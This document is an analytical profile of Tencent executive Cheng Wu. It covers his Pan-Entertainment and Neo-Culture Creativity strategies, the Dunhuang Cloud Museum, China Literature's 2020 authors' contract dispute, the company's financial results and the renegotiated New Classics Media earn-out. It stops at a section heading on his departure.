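# Cheng Wu (程武): his career at Tencent and his part in its "Tech for Good" mission

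## From consumer brands to Tencent vice president: Pan-Entertainment and Tencent Pictures

Cheng Wu (程武), who uses the name Edward Cheng in English, is a Chinese media executive. From 2013 to 2022 he was a vice president of the internet company Tencent, where he ran the film, comics and esports businesses and managed marketing and public relations. From 2020 to 2023 he was also chief executive of China Literature (阅文集团), an online publisher that Tencent controls. He has since moved to Hony Media Group, formerly Huayi Tencent Entertainment, whose *Annual Report 2025* lists him as chief executive. In 2019 Tencent wrote "Tech for Good" (科技向善), the principle that technology should benefit society, into its mission. How far Cheng also spoke for that principle is harder to establish, and depends partly on what his jobs were.

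Cheng is the family name. Financial databases often reverse the two names, as Zonebourse does in its entry on him, *Wu Cheng*. Tencent has made the same mistake in its own English press releases.

Tencent is based in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong. Most people in China know it for the messaging services QQ and WeChat, but games are a large part of the company. It opened its games business in 2003 and later bought stakes in foreign studios such as Riot Games, the maker of League of Legends. By the mid-2010s it was the biggest game company in the world, according to GamesBeat's *Tencent focuses on ‘pan entertainment’ strategy for the Internet*. By September 2015 Tencent Interactive Entertainment, the division that publishes and runs the games, had four lines of business: games, comics and animation, literature, and film (China Culture Daily, 2015). At Tencent, Cheng worked mostly in the last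 three of these and in esports.

### Education and early career

Cheng grew up in Beijing and entered Tsinghua University in 1992 to study theoretical physics, according to *Young Talents in Shanghai*, a short profile by Cang (2020). He later joked that he had wanted to become Einstein but had noticed a big gap between them. After graduating, he spent more than ten years as a manager at foreign companies, including Procter & Gamble, Pepsi and Google. He joined Tencent in 2009, in November according to Zonebourse. He also holds an executive MBA from the Olin Business School at Washington University, according to the official biography in China Literature's *Annual Report 2021* (2022).

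Cheng's role during his first three years at Tencent is unclear. Cang names no post and writes only that the company gave him room to develop his ideas about business strategy. The official biography omits this period and begins in March 2013, when he became a vice president. A start in marketing would be consistent with his earlier work at Procter & Gamble and Pepsi and his later charge of Tencent's marketing department, but neither account places him in games marketing or branding. This gap matters because it includes 2012, the year of the strategy most closely tied to his name.

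### How Pan-Entertainment works

Pan-Entertainment (泛娱乐) was Tencent's strategy in the 2010s for developing one IP across several kinds of entertainment. In the Chinese entertainment business, IP (intellectual property) means a story, character or fictional world that companies can reuse in novels, comics, films, series and games.

The chain often starts with an online novel. Chinese web novelists publish as they write, at about 2,000 words a day, as Cheng explained in The Hollywood Reporter's *Tencent Film Chief on His Hollywood Strategy, China's Box Office Slowdown* (2016). Some readers pay to read on, and others read for free with advertisements. In 2021, an average of 8.7 million users a month paid China Literature RMB39.7 each, or roughly RMB4.1 billion over the year. The publisher also learns which stories people will pay for before anyone spends money on filming or animating them.

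A comic can come next. It costs less than animation or drama, gives the characters faces, and serves as a second test, because core fans' reactions help the publisher choose what to adapt further. In late 2020 China Literature and Tencent Comics set out to turn 300 novels into comics within three years, and more than 100 had appeared by early 2022. The comics bring in some revenue, but their main use seems to be as an inexpensive way to learn which stories to adapt further.

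Animation, drama series and films come next. A publisher that only licenses a novel collects a fee, while the producer covers the cost and receives whatever the platforms or cinemas pay. A publisher that owns a studio can earn the producer's revenue too, but it also takes on the producer's risk. China Literature has owned one since October 2018, when it bought the film and television company New Classics Media. Games work in a similar way. An outside studio pays for the licence and earns money from the players, unless the publisher operates the game itself. Merchandise was still at the pilot stage in 2021. That year, all these IP operations brought China Literature RMB3.2 billion in revenue, less than the RMB5.3 billion from its online business, which is mostly reading and advertising.

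Tencent stood to gain from more than any single licence. It held about 57 percent of China Literature's shares in early 2022, and it also had a comics platform, a video service, a games division and messaging apps where it could advertise everything. A fee that one part of the group paid could become revenue for another.

In 2020, Cheng explained the reason for adapting books into other media by comparing the size of each market. In the figures Cang quotes from him, Chinese e-books were the smallest market, worth only tens of billions of yuan a year. Films were worth 60 billion, television drama between 150 and 200 billion, and games 400 billion.

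*Battle Through the Heavens* (斗破苍穹), a fantasy novel on China Literature's platform, is an example of this chain of adaptations. The first season of a 3D animated version drew 1.4 billion streams in 2017, the most for any Chinese 3D animation that year, according to Tencent's (2018) release about its annual entertainment conference. The same release listed a live-action series of the novel among Tencent Pictures' projects for 2018. Two more animated seasons in 2021 drew over 4 billion views combined, and by then China Literature counted over 10 billion for the whole animation, more than any Japanese anime on Tencent's video service. The animation kept drawing viewers for at least four years, but neither company's figures here include the income from it.

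Cheng liked to stress the system's speed to Americans. He gave The Hollywood Reporter the example of the web novel *Way of Choices* (择天记), which his team looked at adapting as soon as it succeeded. Six months later, the team was shooting a television series. The series came out in 2017 as *Fighter of the Destiny* and is among the titles in a company profile that CA Film Festival published. Adaptations can also begin with a comic, such as *Fox Spirit Matchmaker*, which Tencent picked in 2015. Players could register in advance for its mobile game from April 2018.

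### Who deserves the credit

In April 2018 Tencent called Pan-Entertainment a six-year-old strategy, which puts its start in 2012. The occasion was Cheng's presentation of its successor, Neo-Culture Creativity (新文创), which added cultural value to the commercial aims. The company credited him with the new version and did not name an author for the old one. He is the likeliest candidate, I would have to be guessing to say more

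 than that.

Others also had a part in the pan-entertainment strategy. Mark Ren, Tencent's chief operating officer, explained it to the games industry at ChinaJoy, a trade show in Shanghai, apparently in 2015. He said Tencent had not fully implemented the strategy but had taken "many concrete steps and experiments". According to GamesBeat, those steps were a comics and animation business in 2012, a literature business in 2013 and a film business in 2014. Ren outranked Cheng, and would again at Tencent Pictures.

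Cang goes further, saying Cheng was "influential" in creating Tencent Comics, Tencent Pictures and Tencent Esports. That word is vague, and Cang's profile, which the news service Yicai reproduced from a WeChat account, is friendly to Cheng. China Literature's stock exchange filing is more exact about his later role, saying he was responsible for the strategic planning and day-to-day operation of all three businesses. This is strong evidence that he ran them, but weaker evidence that he founded them.

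He also had managers under him who knew the details of each business. At the 2018 conference Zou Zhengyu, general manager of the animation department, presented the plans for comics, and Hou Miao, another general manager in the games division, presented esports. Tencent had started the esports business only in December 2016. Its main properties were the professional leagues for League of Legends and for Honor of Kings, Tencent's own mobile game. Tencent claimed 22 billion spectators for its tournaments, nearly three times the world's population, so it must have been counting views.

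### Tencent Pictures

Tencent announced Tencent Pictures (腾讯影业) on 17 September 2015, with Cheng as chief executive. Ren ranked above him. *Tencent Establishes Film and TV Production Subsidiary Tencent Pictures* (Marbridge Consulting, 2015) gives Ren's title as president, while *Tencent Draws On IP For Production Plans* (Streamlined Global) gives it as chairman. Some accounts date the company to 2014, which refers to Tencent's first film projects, before Tencent Pictures existed.

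Five days before Tencent Pictures launched, Tencent's video service had announced another film company, Penguin Pictures. Penguin Pictures would make web dramas and take shares in 10 to 15 films a year, China Culture Daily reported, while Tencent Pictures would build on the IP in Tencent's games, comics and novels. Tencent Pictures had three studios, Dameng for comics and animation, Jinhua for games and Heiti for literature. "Movies will no longer be an isolated experience," Cheng said at the launch. He argued that a film's value would lie in books, games and merchandise as well as at the box office.

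The highest-grossing films did not come from this system. The table lists the best-known foreign titles up to 2020, with approximate grosses in US dollars.

| Film | Tencent Pictures' part | Worldwide | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Warcraft* (2016) | Co-investor; marketing in China | 434 million | 213 million |
| *Kong: Skull Island* (2017) | Investor | 566 million | 168 million |
| *Wonder Woman* (2017) | Investor | 821 million | 90 million |
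| *Venom* (2018) | Participant in production | 855 million | 272 million |
| *Bumblebee* (2018) | Participant in production; marketing in China | 467 million | 170 million |
| *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) | Participant in production | 261 million | 50 million |

Tencent Pictures led none of these films. ETCentric describes it as having "invested in" *Wonder Woman* and *Kong: Skull Island*, and Tencent (2019) wrote that it had "participated in the production" of *Venom* and *Bumblebee*, which can mean a small share. Other companies owned the stories, so the films' grosses are weak evidence of whether Pan-Entertainment worked.

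*Warcraft* is the most informative case, because Cheng described what Tencent added. Tencent invested in the film worldwide but worked on marketing and distribution only in China, with the American producer Legendary. WeChat users sent the film's promotional emoticons more than 100 million times, and Tencent ran events in 193 cities. About half of the film's takings came from China. Cheng was careful not to blame the American marketing for the weaker result in the United States, and he acknowledged that some films do well in one country and not in another. Still, the case suggests that Tencent gave Hollywood studios a way to reach Chinese audiences as well as money.

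In a December 2016 interview, Cheng said he was looking for acquisitions, possibly in Hollywood, that would help Tencent make its own blockbusters "instead of just writing cheques for them", as the South China Morning Post's *Tencent hunts for Hollywood deals to feed China’s film boom* put it. Tencent had been planning its own films since at least March 2015, when its games division announced five in which it would be the main investor and keep control, including adaptations of its games *QQ Speed* and *QQ Dancer*. Neither adaptation was among the seven films on Tencent Pictures' list for 2018.

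In August 2018, China Film Insider's *Headlines from China* summarized Chinese coverage as saying that Tencent Pictures had not released a significant success in the three years since its launch. Its best-known film that year, *IPartment*, had drawn attention mainly for a scandal over copying. *Venom* and *Bumblebee* came out later, but they were Hollywood films and so don't refute that judgment. *Shanghai Fortress*, a science-fiction film from the company's own slate, took only about $16 million in China in 2019. The war film *The Eight Hundred* took about $460 million in 2020. Tencent Pictures was among its backers, but the studio Huayi Brothers led it.

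The strategy worked better in television. Tencent Pictures' plans in 2018 included a series based on the web novel *Joy of Life* (庆余年), and by early 2022 China Literature was working on a sequel.

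## Neo-Culture Creativity, his 2018 strategy for joining technology and culture

Cheng announced Neo-Culture Creativity, the successor to Pan-Entertainment, in Beijing in April 2018 at UP2018, Tencent's annual entertainment conference. Tencent's release gives two dates for the announcement. It first dates his presentation to 23 April, but later says the company introduced the strategic thinking on the first day, 22 April, and kept the second for news from each business. RADII's *Tencent Eyes Entertainment Expansion with “Neo-Culture Creativity” Strategy* (2018) also dates the conference to 22 April, so that is probably the right day. Forbes China's *2021 Tengyun Summit has come to a successful conclusion* (2021) says Cheng first proposed the idea in March 2018. He may have tried it out somewhere that month, but he presented it as Tencent's strategy at the April conference.

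### What it added to Pan-Entertainment

Cheng defined the strategy as "mutually promoting the cultural value and industrial value of content" (quoted in He Wei, *Tencent fortifies cultural focus, content creation*, China Daily, 2018). He expected this to make Tencent more efficient at producing digital culture and developing IP. His official biography from 2021 adds the aim "to create more Chinese cultural symbols".

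Industrial value is the money a story earns. Cheng did not define cultural value at the launch, but from his examples he seems to have meant stories and images that carry Chinese history, art or morals. The examples also suggest how the two values were supposed to support each other. A museum or a literary classic gives a game material that people already respect, and the game brings that material to a young audience. If the audience pays, the company has a reason to make more games of this kind.

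The English translations obscure one part of the definition. Cheng wanted to reach his goal through wider connections, which Tencent's release translated as "broader mainframe connections" and China Daily as "a centralized connection of channels". The Chinese word was probably 主体, which here means participants, as 中国经济信息社 (2021), the China Economic Information Service, used it in a similar sentence about IP. If so, Cheng was talking about bringing in partners from outside the entertainment business, such as museums.

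Cheng named two improvements on Pan-Entertainment. Tencent would pay more systematic attention to the cultural value of its IP, and it would draw on more partners and cultural resources when creating IP. He also asked for patience, because "culture is a product of time". In practice, Tencent would now consider whether a story was worth passing on, as well as whether it could succeed in another medium, which had been the test under Pan-Entertainment. Cheng offered no way to measure whether a story was worth passing on.

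Part of the launch relabelled existing work. Tencent Pictures sorted its released and planned titles into five "cultural series". One of these, International Expedition, included *Warcraft*, *Kong: Skull Island* and *Wonder Woman*, which had already been in cinemas, and it is hard to see how they promoted Chinese cultural symbols. The strategy's best-known example came from a partnership with the Dunhuang Academy, which looks after the Mogao Caves. That partnership also predated the strategy, with a signing ceremony on 29 December 2017.

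The strategy also included new projects. Tencent announced four experimental games, including a simulation of cancer treatment and a game about a shaman, and agreed with the National Library of China to collect and preserve information about traditional games.

### The argument of the 2021 essay

Cheng made his fullest case in English for joining technology and culture in January 2021, when HAS Magazine, a humanities and arts magazine, published his essay *Using Technology and Culture to Create New Hope*. The essay does not use the phrase "Tech for Good". It begins with the pandemic, which had cut physical ties between people and, at its peak, kept up to 1.5 billion schoolchildren out of class. Cheng argues that people were forming new ties online, and that culture, with technology's help, "may be the best antidote" to their anxiety. He then describes several Tencent products that brought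 traditional culture to large audiences, and argues more generally that technology and culture have never been opposed and that only culture can give technology new meaning.

The first step is clearly true. Cheng supports the second with videos of musicians performing online and ordinary people singing from their balconies. The videos show that people wanted company and found some of it on the internet, but not that culture relieved anxiety better than, for example, a phone call to a friend. Cheng doesn't compare culture with anything else.

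Nearly all the remaining evidence comes from Tencent's own products, and most of it is audience figures, such as the more than 16 billion views cited for the television series *Joy of Life*. These figures can show reach, but they don't support Cheng's claims about comfort, values and understanding between generations.

He cites the anthropologist Margaret Mead for the idea that older people must now learn from younger ones, and calls this "Post-Figurative Culture". Mead called it prefigurative, and used "postfigurative" for cultures where children learn from their elders. The mistake may be a translator's, and it doesn't affect his point. But the products he goes on to praise are mostly postfigurative in Mead's sense, since they pass old stories down to the young.

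The last step in Cheng's argument is the weakest. He asserts that technology and culture have never been on opposing sides, but doesn't defend the claim or consider any hard cases. Tencent's own games were one such case. At UP2018, its games division had presented better parental controls, which help parents manage how much their children play. A company builds these controls because some families find that a game crowds out other things. In the essay, Cheng mentions only Tencent's ambition that games should "bring positive influences to people's lives".

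### The Mogao Caves Cloud Museum

Tencent and the Dunhuang Academy opened the Cloud Museum, which gives virtual access to art from the Mogao Caves, on 20 February 2020. The caves are a complex of Buddhist grottoes near Dunhuang, in north-western China, with murals and statues from the 4th to the 14th century. The museum is a mini-program, a small application that runs inside WeChat or QQ. Tencent's *Digital Exhibition Gives Virtual Access to Dunhuang Mogao Treasures* (2021), the source for the opening date, calls it Dunhuang E-Tour.

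Users could look at the caves and read the stories behind the murals. An electronic calendar sent them one mural a day with its Buddhist fable. They could also voice short animated films, alone or with family, and share the results. Cheng himself voiced a storyteller in one episode. The first film, *The Deer and the Snitch*, retells the mural of the nine-coloured deer in Cave 257. *Dunhuang Mogao Caves Impact on Adolescent Cultural Heritage Education with New Media* (Du and Zhang, 2023) describes how the film's makers worked from high-resolution photographs and tried to keep the texture and line of the original painting. Another feature let users design a silk scarf from more than 200 details of the murals. Tencent (2022) reported that people made over 100,000 designs in two days.

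Cheng said the museum had received more than 21 million visits. Other totals differ and measure different things. The latest total below comes from the Chinese news site Huanqiu.

| Date of the figure | Total | Unit | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2020 | 37 million | Views, "entire network" | Du and Zhang |
| January 2021 (essay published) | Over 21 million | Visits | Cheng |
| First year after launch | Over 50 million | Views | Tencent |
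| May 2021 | 39.88 million | Users | Tencent |
| 2023 | Over 60 million | Visits | Huanqiu |

Some of these figures could be consistent, since one visit can produce several views and Cheng's number may have been months old when the magazine printed it. The 39.88 million "users" are harder to believe. If they were separate people, two years later the average user had made only about one and a half visits, despite a calendar meant to bring them back daily. Someone probably relabelled visits as users.

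Even by the lowest figure, the museum reached many people. It also opened when many museums were shut, so some users could not have visited one otherwise. The visit count is decent evidence that the museum benefited people.

The count includes people who opened the program for five seconds as well as those who spent an evening looking at the murals, and it doesn't measure whether anyone learned or remembered anything. Many visits seem to have come in bursts, with over 2 million on the first day. After Tencent and the academy added the Digital Library Cave, a detailed 3D reconstruction, Tencent counted 14 million users in one week, according to China Bound's *Gaming technology enables worldwide culture sharing*. Curiosity about something new would produce that pattern whether or not people stayed.

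The dubbing figures are more informative, because recording a voice takes some effort. Du and Zhang report that 140,000 users had done so by the end of 2020, about one for every 260 views. That is a small share, but a large number of people for a museum activity.

To show a cultural benefit, a researcher would have to test what users knew before and after, or compare them with people who had never opened the program. Du and Zhang did neither. They reviewed the literature and described the film as a case, and both worked for the Dunhuang Academy, which produced it. Ai, Chiu and Ho (2024), in *Social media analytics of user evaluation*, come closer to an outside test. They analysed comments on the social network Weibo about the Tencent–Dunhuang products, including games and music, and found that landscapes and dubbing were among the features that interested users more. This supports Cheng's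 view that people like to take part as well as look. But people who post about a product are not typical of its users, and their interest doesn't show that they learned anything.

Tencent also argues that virtual visits protect the caves from the wear of tourism. That could be true, and a drop in visitors to the caves would support it, but a popular website could equally make people want to go.

### The Three Kingdoms in Honor of Kings

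Cheng's example from games is an edition of Honor of Kings that Tencent released in July 2020. It drew on the Three Kingdoms period (220 to 280 AD), when the states of Wei, Shu and Wu divided China. The developers invited experts, who contributed material on politics, daily life, geography and city planning. Cheng writes that the aim was to make every detail accurate.

One of the experts, the historian Ge Jianxiong of Fudan University, described a looser standard than accuracy in every detail. He said games should be true to historical values but "not confined to historical facts". He thought, sensibly, that a game had to be entertaining first and could invent scenes.

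Cheng concludes that traditional culture had "won a massive following among young people", but gives no figures. Honor of Kings already had 160 million monthly players in 2018, RADII reported, and Cheng himself notes that the Three Kingdoms stories it used were popular throughout East Asia. Figures on how many players went on to read about the history would help show whether the edition brought anyone closer to it.

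### The Tengyun Summit and "China stories"

On 8 June 2021, Cheng set out three directions for the strategy at the Tengyun Summit, a culture conference that Tencent and China Literature hosted in Shanghai. On content, he wanted it to draw on traditional culture, develop home-grown IP and "tell China stories well" (He Wei, 2021, *Tencent seeks to tell better stories about China*). On method, he wanted an open system in which many people create together. The third direction concerned the strategy's purpose. According to Forbes China, Cheng called people's well-being both the starting point and the final goal, and wanted technology to empower people and creative works to nourish them.

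Cheng's 2018 definition of the strategy focused on value and efficiency, while his Shanghai speech put Chinese tradition first and ended with human well-being as the goal. "Tell China's stories well" is also an official slogan, which Xi Jinping has used since 2013. Another speaker at the summit, Ren Zhonglun of the China Film Association, called it the most fundamental guiding principle of Chinese film.

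### Commerce, state policy and outside opinion

The strategy closely matched official policy. In its 2021 report on IP, the China Economic Information Service began from the Communist Party's goal of making China a cultural power by 2035, and called building "Chinese cultural symbols" a task for the whole industry. Cheng had been using much the same language. At the 2019 conference, Tencent announced an opera-themed costume for an Honor of Kings character, made with the culture department of Zhejiang province (Tencent, *UP2019*, 2019).

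Game companies had a business reason to stay close to the state. *Games With a Continuum* (Jiang and Fung, 2017), which drew on interviews and fieldwork in the online game industry, argued that the state used technology to promote a popular nationalism that the authorities could accept and easily censor, and that companies which went along had a good chance of prevailing. The study predates Cheng's strategy and does not assess it, but its argument does predict a strategy of that kind.

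Customer demand was another reason for Tencent to use traditional culture. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site, described traditional content as a lucrative way for game companies to follow a growing trend, with patriotic players as an eager market. More than 40 million players acquired Tencent's Dunhuang costume for Honor of Kings, about the same as the number of "users" the Cloud Museum had in May 2021. He Wei's 2018 article reported that Tencent believed content could create long-term value and "get its users hooked".

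Much of the praise came from people with a connection to Tencent. In July 2020 the company signed a partnership with the International Council for Philosophy and Human Sciences (CIPSH), a partner of UNESCO. The council agreed to study Neo-Culture Creativity, starting with Tencent's own work (CIPSH, 2020). HAS Magazine, which ran Cheng's essay, lists the project on its website. Council officials then praised the strategy at the Tengyun Summit. Li (2021), a user of China Literature's platform, also wrote favourably about it in *Neo-Culture Creativity Builds a Creative Ecosystem Full of Creativity and Vitality*, but raised a problem that Cheng's essay leaves out. Li pointed out that people without good access to digital technology get little from a digital museum, and wanted government and companies to address this together.

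Tencent was open about its closeness to the state. Zhang Wei, a vice president of its games division, credited "the strong support of national policies and regulators" in remarks about games and culture reported in PocketGamer.biz's *Tencent and other Chinese gaming companies to help promote Chinese culture*. Cheng was also open about the commercial aim, which is half of his definition. He said less about which value should take priority when the two conflict. His essay approaches such a conflict only once, when discussing historical accuracy in Honor of Kings, and Ge's answer there was that the game must entertain first.

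## Running China Literature, and leaving Tencent

On 27 April 2020 China Literature replaced its founding managers with executives from Tencent. Cheng became chief executive while remaining a Tencent vice president, and Hou Xiaonan, a vice president in Tencent's Platform and Content Group, became president. Wu Wenhui, the best known of the four outgoing managers, had founded the literature site Qidian.com and was one of China Literature's two chief executives. He kept a 2.65 percent stake and stayed on the board until April 2021.

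Cheng already knew China Literature. Cang calls him a key player in the 2015 deal that merged Shanda Literature into it, and says he served as a director afterwards.

### Why Tencent changed the management

China Literature once earned over 90 percent of its revenue from reading fees, which it shared with authors, but by 2020 free reading apps were competing for the same readers. In April 2020 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said most of the novels on its Toutiao app were now free. Only 4.5 percent of China Literature's 229 million monthly users paid that year.

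China Literature's other source of income was IP, from licences and from New Classics Media's productions. In the second half of 2019 its IP revenue more than tripled to RMB3.33 billion, while revenue from everything else grew by 5 percent, according to Caixin's *China Literature Replaces Founding Managers With Team of Tencent Executives* (2020). The comparison overstates the IP business's underlying growth, because China Literature completed its purchase of New Classics Media on 31 October 2018, and the second half of 2018 therefore included only two months of the studio's sales.

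A film executive told Caixin that Wu's team understood reading better than the new IP business. Wu said the company was entering a new stage and needed new managers. Cheng had the IP experience that Wu's team lacked. A Tencent source credited him with a hit 2019 series based on a China Literature novel, probably *Joy of Life*, which came out late that year. Investors approved of the change in management, and China Literature's shares rose 14.4 percent the next day.

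Cheng based his case for moving beyond reading on the market sizes quoted earlier, from tens of billions of yuan for e-books to 400 billion for games. Shine's *Tencent execs join online reading platform in management reshuffle* puts the online reading market at 28.88 billion yuan in 2019. By these figures, the games market was about 14 times as large.

But series are expensive to make, so in 2019 China Literature kept only 34 fen of each yuan from IP and other sales after direct costs, compared with 57 fen of each yuan of online revenue. Moving into IP would pay off only if the company could improve that margin or sell a great deal more.

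Cheng expected this to take time. He told Cang that a good film or series needed at least three years, and that he planned to stay until he retired.

### The authors' dispute

Authors began protesting online within days of his appointment. They objected to a contract that gave China Literature the copyright in their novels, including translations, adaptations and spin-offs. If the company was dissatisfied with a novel, it could have someone else continue the story without the author's consent. *China Literature E-Writers Lay Down Pens to Protest Against Contract* (Zhang, 2020) also reports a clause that let the company run social media accounts in an author's name.

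On 5 May some authors stopped updating their stories. They called it "May-5-No-Updating-Day", according to Global Times' *Chinese web writers go on strike over copyright controversy* (2020). By the next morning, posts about it had over 300 million reads on the social network Weibo.

The company replied that the contract dated from September 2019, before the new managers arrived. This is probably true, although the new managers had an obvious interest in saying so. Cheng had been in charge for only a few days when the protest began, hardly long enough to draft a contract and impose it on authors. Xu (2020), in *China Literature Issues New Contracts; Writers Get Copyright Guarantee*, dates the contract to about May 2020, which is hard to reconcile with protests that started in April. Tencent already controlled the company in September 2019, however, so the earlier date is a better defence for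 Cheng's team than for Tencent.

The authors' main fears about money were that free reading would cut their income and that China Literature would sell their stories to Tencent cheaply or give them away, as Caixin's *Tencent Literature Unit Tries to Make Peace With Agitated Authors* (2020) reported.

A made-up example shows why the second fear was reasonable. Suppose a game licence is worth RMB10 million and the author gets half. If Tencent pays only RMB2 million, the author receives RMB1 million instead of RMB5 million, and China Literature also loses RMB4 million. With 57 percent of China Literature, Tencent bears about RMB2.3 million of that loss but saves RMB8 million on the licence, so it comes out about RMB5.7 million ahead. Tencent therefore had an incentive to underpay, but this doesn't prove that it did.

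Cheng and Hou met leading authors on 6 May. They promised to expand paid reading, let authors decide which works would be free, and give them a share of earnings from adaptations and translations. *China Literature Rewrites Contracts After Authors Complain of Exploitation* (Zhang, 2020) reports that they also promised new contracts within a month. Authors would remain contractors but keep benefits such as attendance subsidies.

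The new contracts came out on 3 June, in time. They replaced the single contract with these options:

| Contract | Rights the author gives up | Author's share of net income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | None; the work is free to read | None |
| Authorization, version A | Copyright until it expires, 50 years after the author's death | 50 percent, plus benefits |
| Authorization, version B | Copyright until 20 years after the author finishes the work | 70 percent, with no guaranteed benefits |
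| In-depth cooperation | Limited rights, on terms for senior writers | Varies |

Caixin's *Tencent-Backed China Literature Appeases Authors With New Contracts* (2020) reports that several authors said the contracts had more or less resolved their concerns, while others still worried about free reading. It also reports that authors could refuse to make a work free, but the contracts didn't specify what they would earn if they agreed. Tencent said the platform would settle that with them separately.

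Xu quoted a writer who argued that new authors had little choice. The basic contract paid nothing, and the in-depth one was for senior writers. Version B offered a larger share, but the platform didn't have to recommend the novel, and a newcomer's work was hard to find among 12 million others. Given the shares under each version, Version B paid better only if the novel could earn at least 71 percent as much without the platform's help as with it. A beginner probably couldn't manage that, though an established author might.

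The new managers fixed the worst terms quickly, and established authors gained the most. China Literature later reported that some of its top-ranked writers had returned because of the changes. It had more than 9 million writers by the end of 2020, up from 8.1 million, although registrations don't measure writers' satisfaction.

### Results from 2020 to 2022

The table shows China Literature's results under Cheng, with 2019 for comparison. Adjusted profit leaves out items such as write-downs and gains on investments. From 2020, the IP figures include online audiobooks and comics, which added about RMB0.09 billion that year.

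| RMB billion, except the last row | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 8.35 | 8.53 | 8.67 | 7.63 |
| of which online business | 3.71 | 4.84 | 5.31 | 4.36 |
| of which IP and other | 4.64 | 3.68 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Shareholders' profit or loss | 1.10 | −4.48 | 1.85 | 0.61 |
| Adjusted profit | 1.19 | 0.92 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Average monthly paying readers, millions | 9.8 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 7.9 |

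Nearly all of China Literature's large 2020 loss came from writing down the value of New Classics Media, a studio it had bought earlier. The company's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2020* records a write-down of RMB4.41 billion. Most of that was goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the assets a buyer can identify. China Literature took the write-down because it no longer expected the studio to earn enough to justify its price. No cash left the company in 2020 as a result.

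The company earned RMB895 million of its RMB917 million adjusted profit for 2020 in the second half of the year, and it credited its new managers with the turnaround. They probably deserve some of the credit, but the pandemic had also delayed film and television projects, so part of the recovery might have happened under any management.

The profits for the next two years also need adjusting. The 2021 figure includes a gain of RMB1.08 billion from selling a stake in the audio company Shenzhen Lanren. Without such items, profit rose slightly in 2022, according to China Literature's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2022*. The rise came from cost-cutting, as gross profit fell by RMB0.57 billion but the company spent RMB0.70 billion less on marketing.

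Cheng's plan to move beyond reading had mixed results. IP and other sales fell from 56 percent of revenue in 2019 to 43 percent in 2022, the opposite of what one would expect from his argument about market sizes. But they became much more profitable. The company kept 58 fen of each yuan of these sales after direct costs in 2022, up from 34 in 2019, and its gross profit from them rose by 19 percent even though their revenue fell by 30 percent. It spent RMB0.66 billion on producing series and films in 2022, down from RMB2.13 billion in 2019.

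Paid reading also had mixed results. The number of paying readers fell by almost a quarter between 2020 and 2022, partly because more people read for free and partly because the company advertised less. Yet revenue from the Qidian app, one of its main paid products, rose by more than 30 percent in 2022. China Literature's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) attributes this partly to anti-piracy measures, and reports that about 40 percent of the app's new users over 30 days came from pirate sites.

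### The New Classics Media deal

China Literature had agreed in August 2018 to pay up to RMB15.5 billion for New Classics Media. China Literature's shares fell by as much as 13 percent that day, according to Bloomberg's *China Literature Falls After $2.3 Billion Deal for New Classics* (2018). Tencent was both one of the sellers and China Literature's controlling shareholder.

Ding (2022), in *Two Tencent Vice Presidents Step Down*, says Cheng took charge of the acquisition in 2018. If that is right, he shares responsibility with his predecessors for a price that his own company judged too high two years later.

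The studio's managers were to receive up to RMB10.2 billion of the price, some of it in yearly instalments that depended on profit. This arrangement, called an earn-out, protects the buyer, who pays less if the business earns less than the sellers promised. On 27 August 2020, four months after Cheng took over, China Literature agreed to change the earn-out.

China Literature's *Major and Connected Transaction* (2020) sets out both versions. Under the old one, New Classics Media had to earn RMB900 million in 2020 for its managers to receive the last instalment in full. That instalment was a fifth of their total price, about RMB2.04 billion in cash and shares. For any shortfall, the company would deduct

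(900 million − actual profit) ÷ 2,100 million × 10.2 billion.

The studio earned RMB407 million by the agreement's measure. The deduction would therefore have been about RMB2.40 billion, more than the instalment. The managers would have received nothing and would have owed China Literature roughly RMB356 million.

The new version spread the same maximum payment over five years and lowered the targets. For 2020, the managers would get nothing if the studio earned less than RMB200 million, a proportionate payment above that, and the full amount from RMB400 million. The studio earned RMB407 million, so they just qualified for the full amount, which was RMB204 million in cash and about 3 million shares. From 2021, the two thresholds were RMB300 million and RMB500 million.

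China Literature argued that the pandemic and changes in the film and television industry had made the old target unreasonable. That is fair for 2020, when filming stopped, but the studio had also missed its targets before the pandemic. It earned RMB324 million in 2018 and RMB538 million in 2019, against targets of RMB500 million and RMB700 million (calculated from the deductions).

A better reason for the change was to keep the people who made the series, since the production company wouldn't be worth much without them. In return for the easier terms, the founder, Cao Huayi, would have to make a repayment if he left or joined a competitor before the end of 2024. Under the formula, he would have owed about RMB216 million, his share of what the managers would have owed under the old terms. The sellers also accepted limits on selling their shares until April 2025.

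The studio did become steadier. It contributed profits of RMB534 million in 2021 and RMB538 million in 2022, and its managers again earned the full payment for 2022. But China Literature had to write down more of the purchase's value after Cheng left. Bamboo Works' *China Literature sees red on acquisition related goodwill impairment* reported an expected write-down of RMB1.05 to 1.15 billion for 2024, and another of RMB1.8 billion followed for 2025. Together with the goodwill written off in 2020, these write-downs total about RMB6.9 billion, more than two-fifths of the maximum price.

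### Working with Tencent Pictures

Under Cheng, a joint committee connected New Classics Media, Tencent Pictures and China Literature's own film unit. Because he led both China Literature and Tencent Pictures, he could settle what had once been disagreements between separate companies. China Literature also set up a central team to select novels and plan their adaptations, so that it would treat a licence as the start of a long project rather than as a single sale.

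Tencent Pictures had already worked on *Joy of Life*, which was based on a China Literature novel. All three studios then jointly produced the series *My Heroic Husband*, also based on a China Literature novel. The series was popular enough that a Korean streaming service licensed the story for its own version.

The biggest success of 2022, *A Lifelong Journey* (人世间), was adapted from a printed novel rather than a web novel: Liang Xiaosheng's book of the same name, which had won the Mao Dun Literature Prize. China Literature reported that the series had the best prime-time ratings in eight years on CCTV-1, the main state television channel, and that Disney had licensed the overseas rights. The series is good evidence that the studios could make a hit, but weaker evidence that a system built on web novels worked.

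In February 2022 Tencent moved Tencent Pictures into its Corporate Development Group under Cheng. Lee, writing for the technology site TechNode, cited a Chinese report that the studio would now focus on socially responsible content and promoting Chinese core values. New Classics Media and China Literature's film unit would develop the commercial IP. An unnamed source gave *A Lifelong Journey* as an example of what Tencent Pictures should make. Lee linked the change to the government's pressure on technology companies, which is plausible given the timing.

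### Leaving Tencent and China Literature

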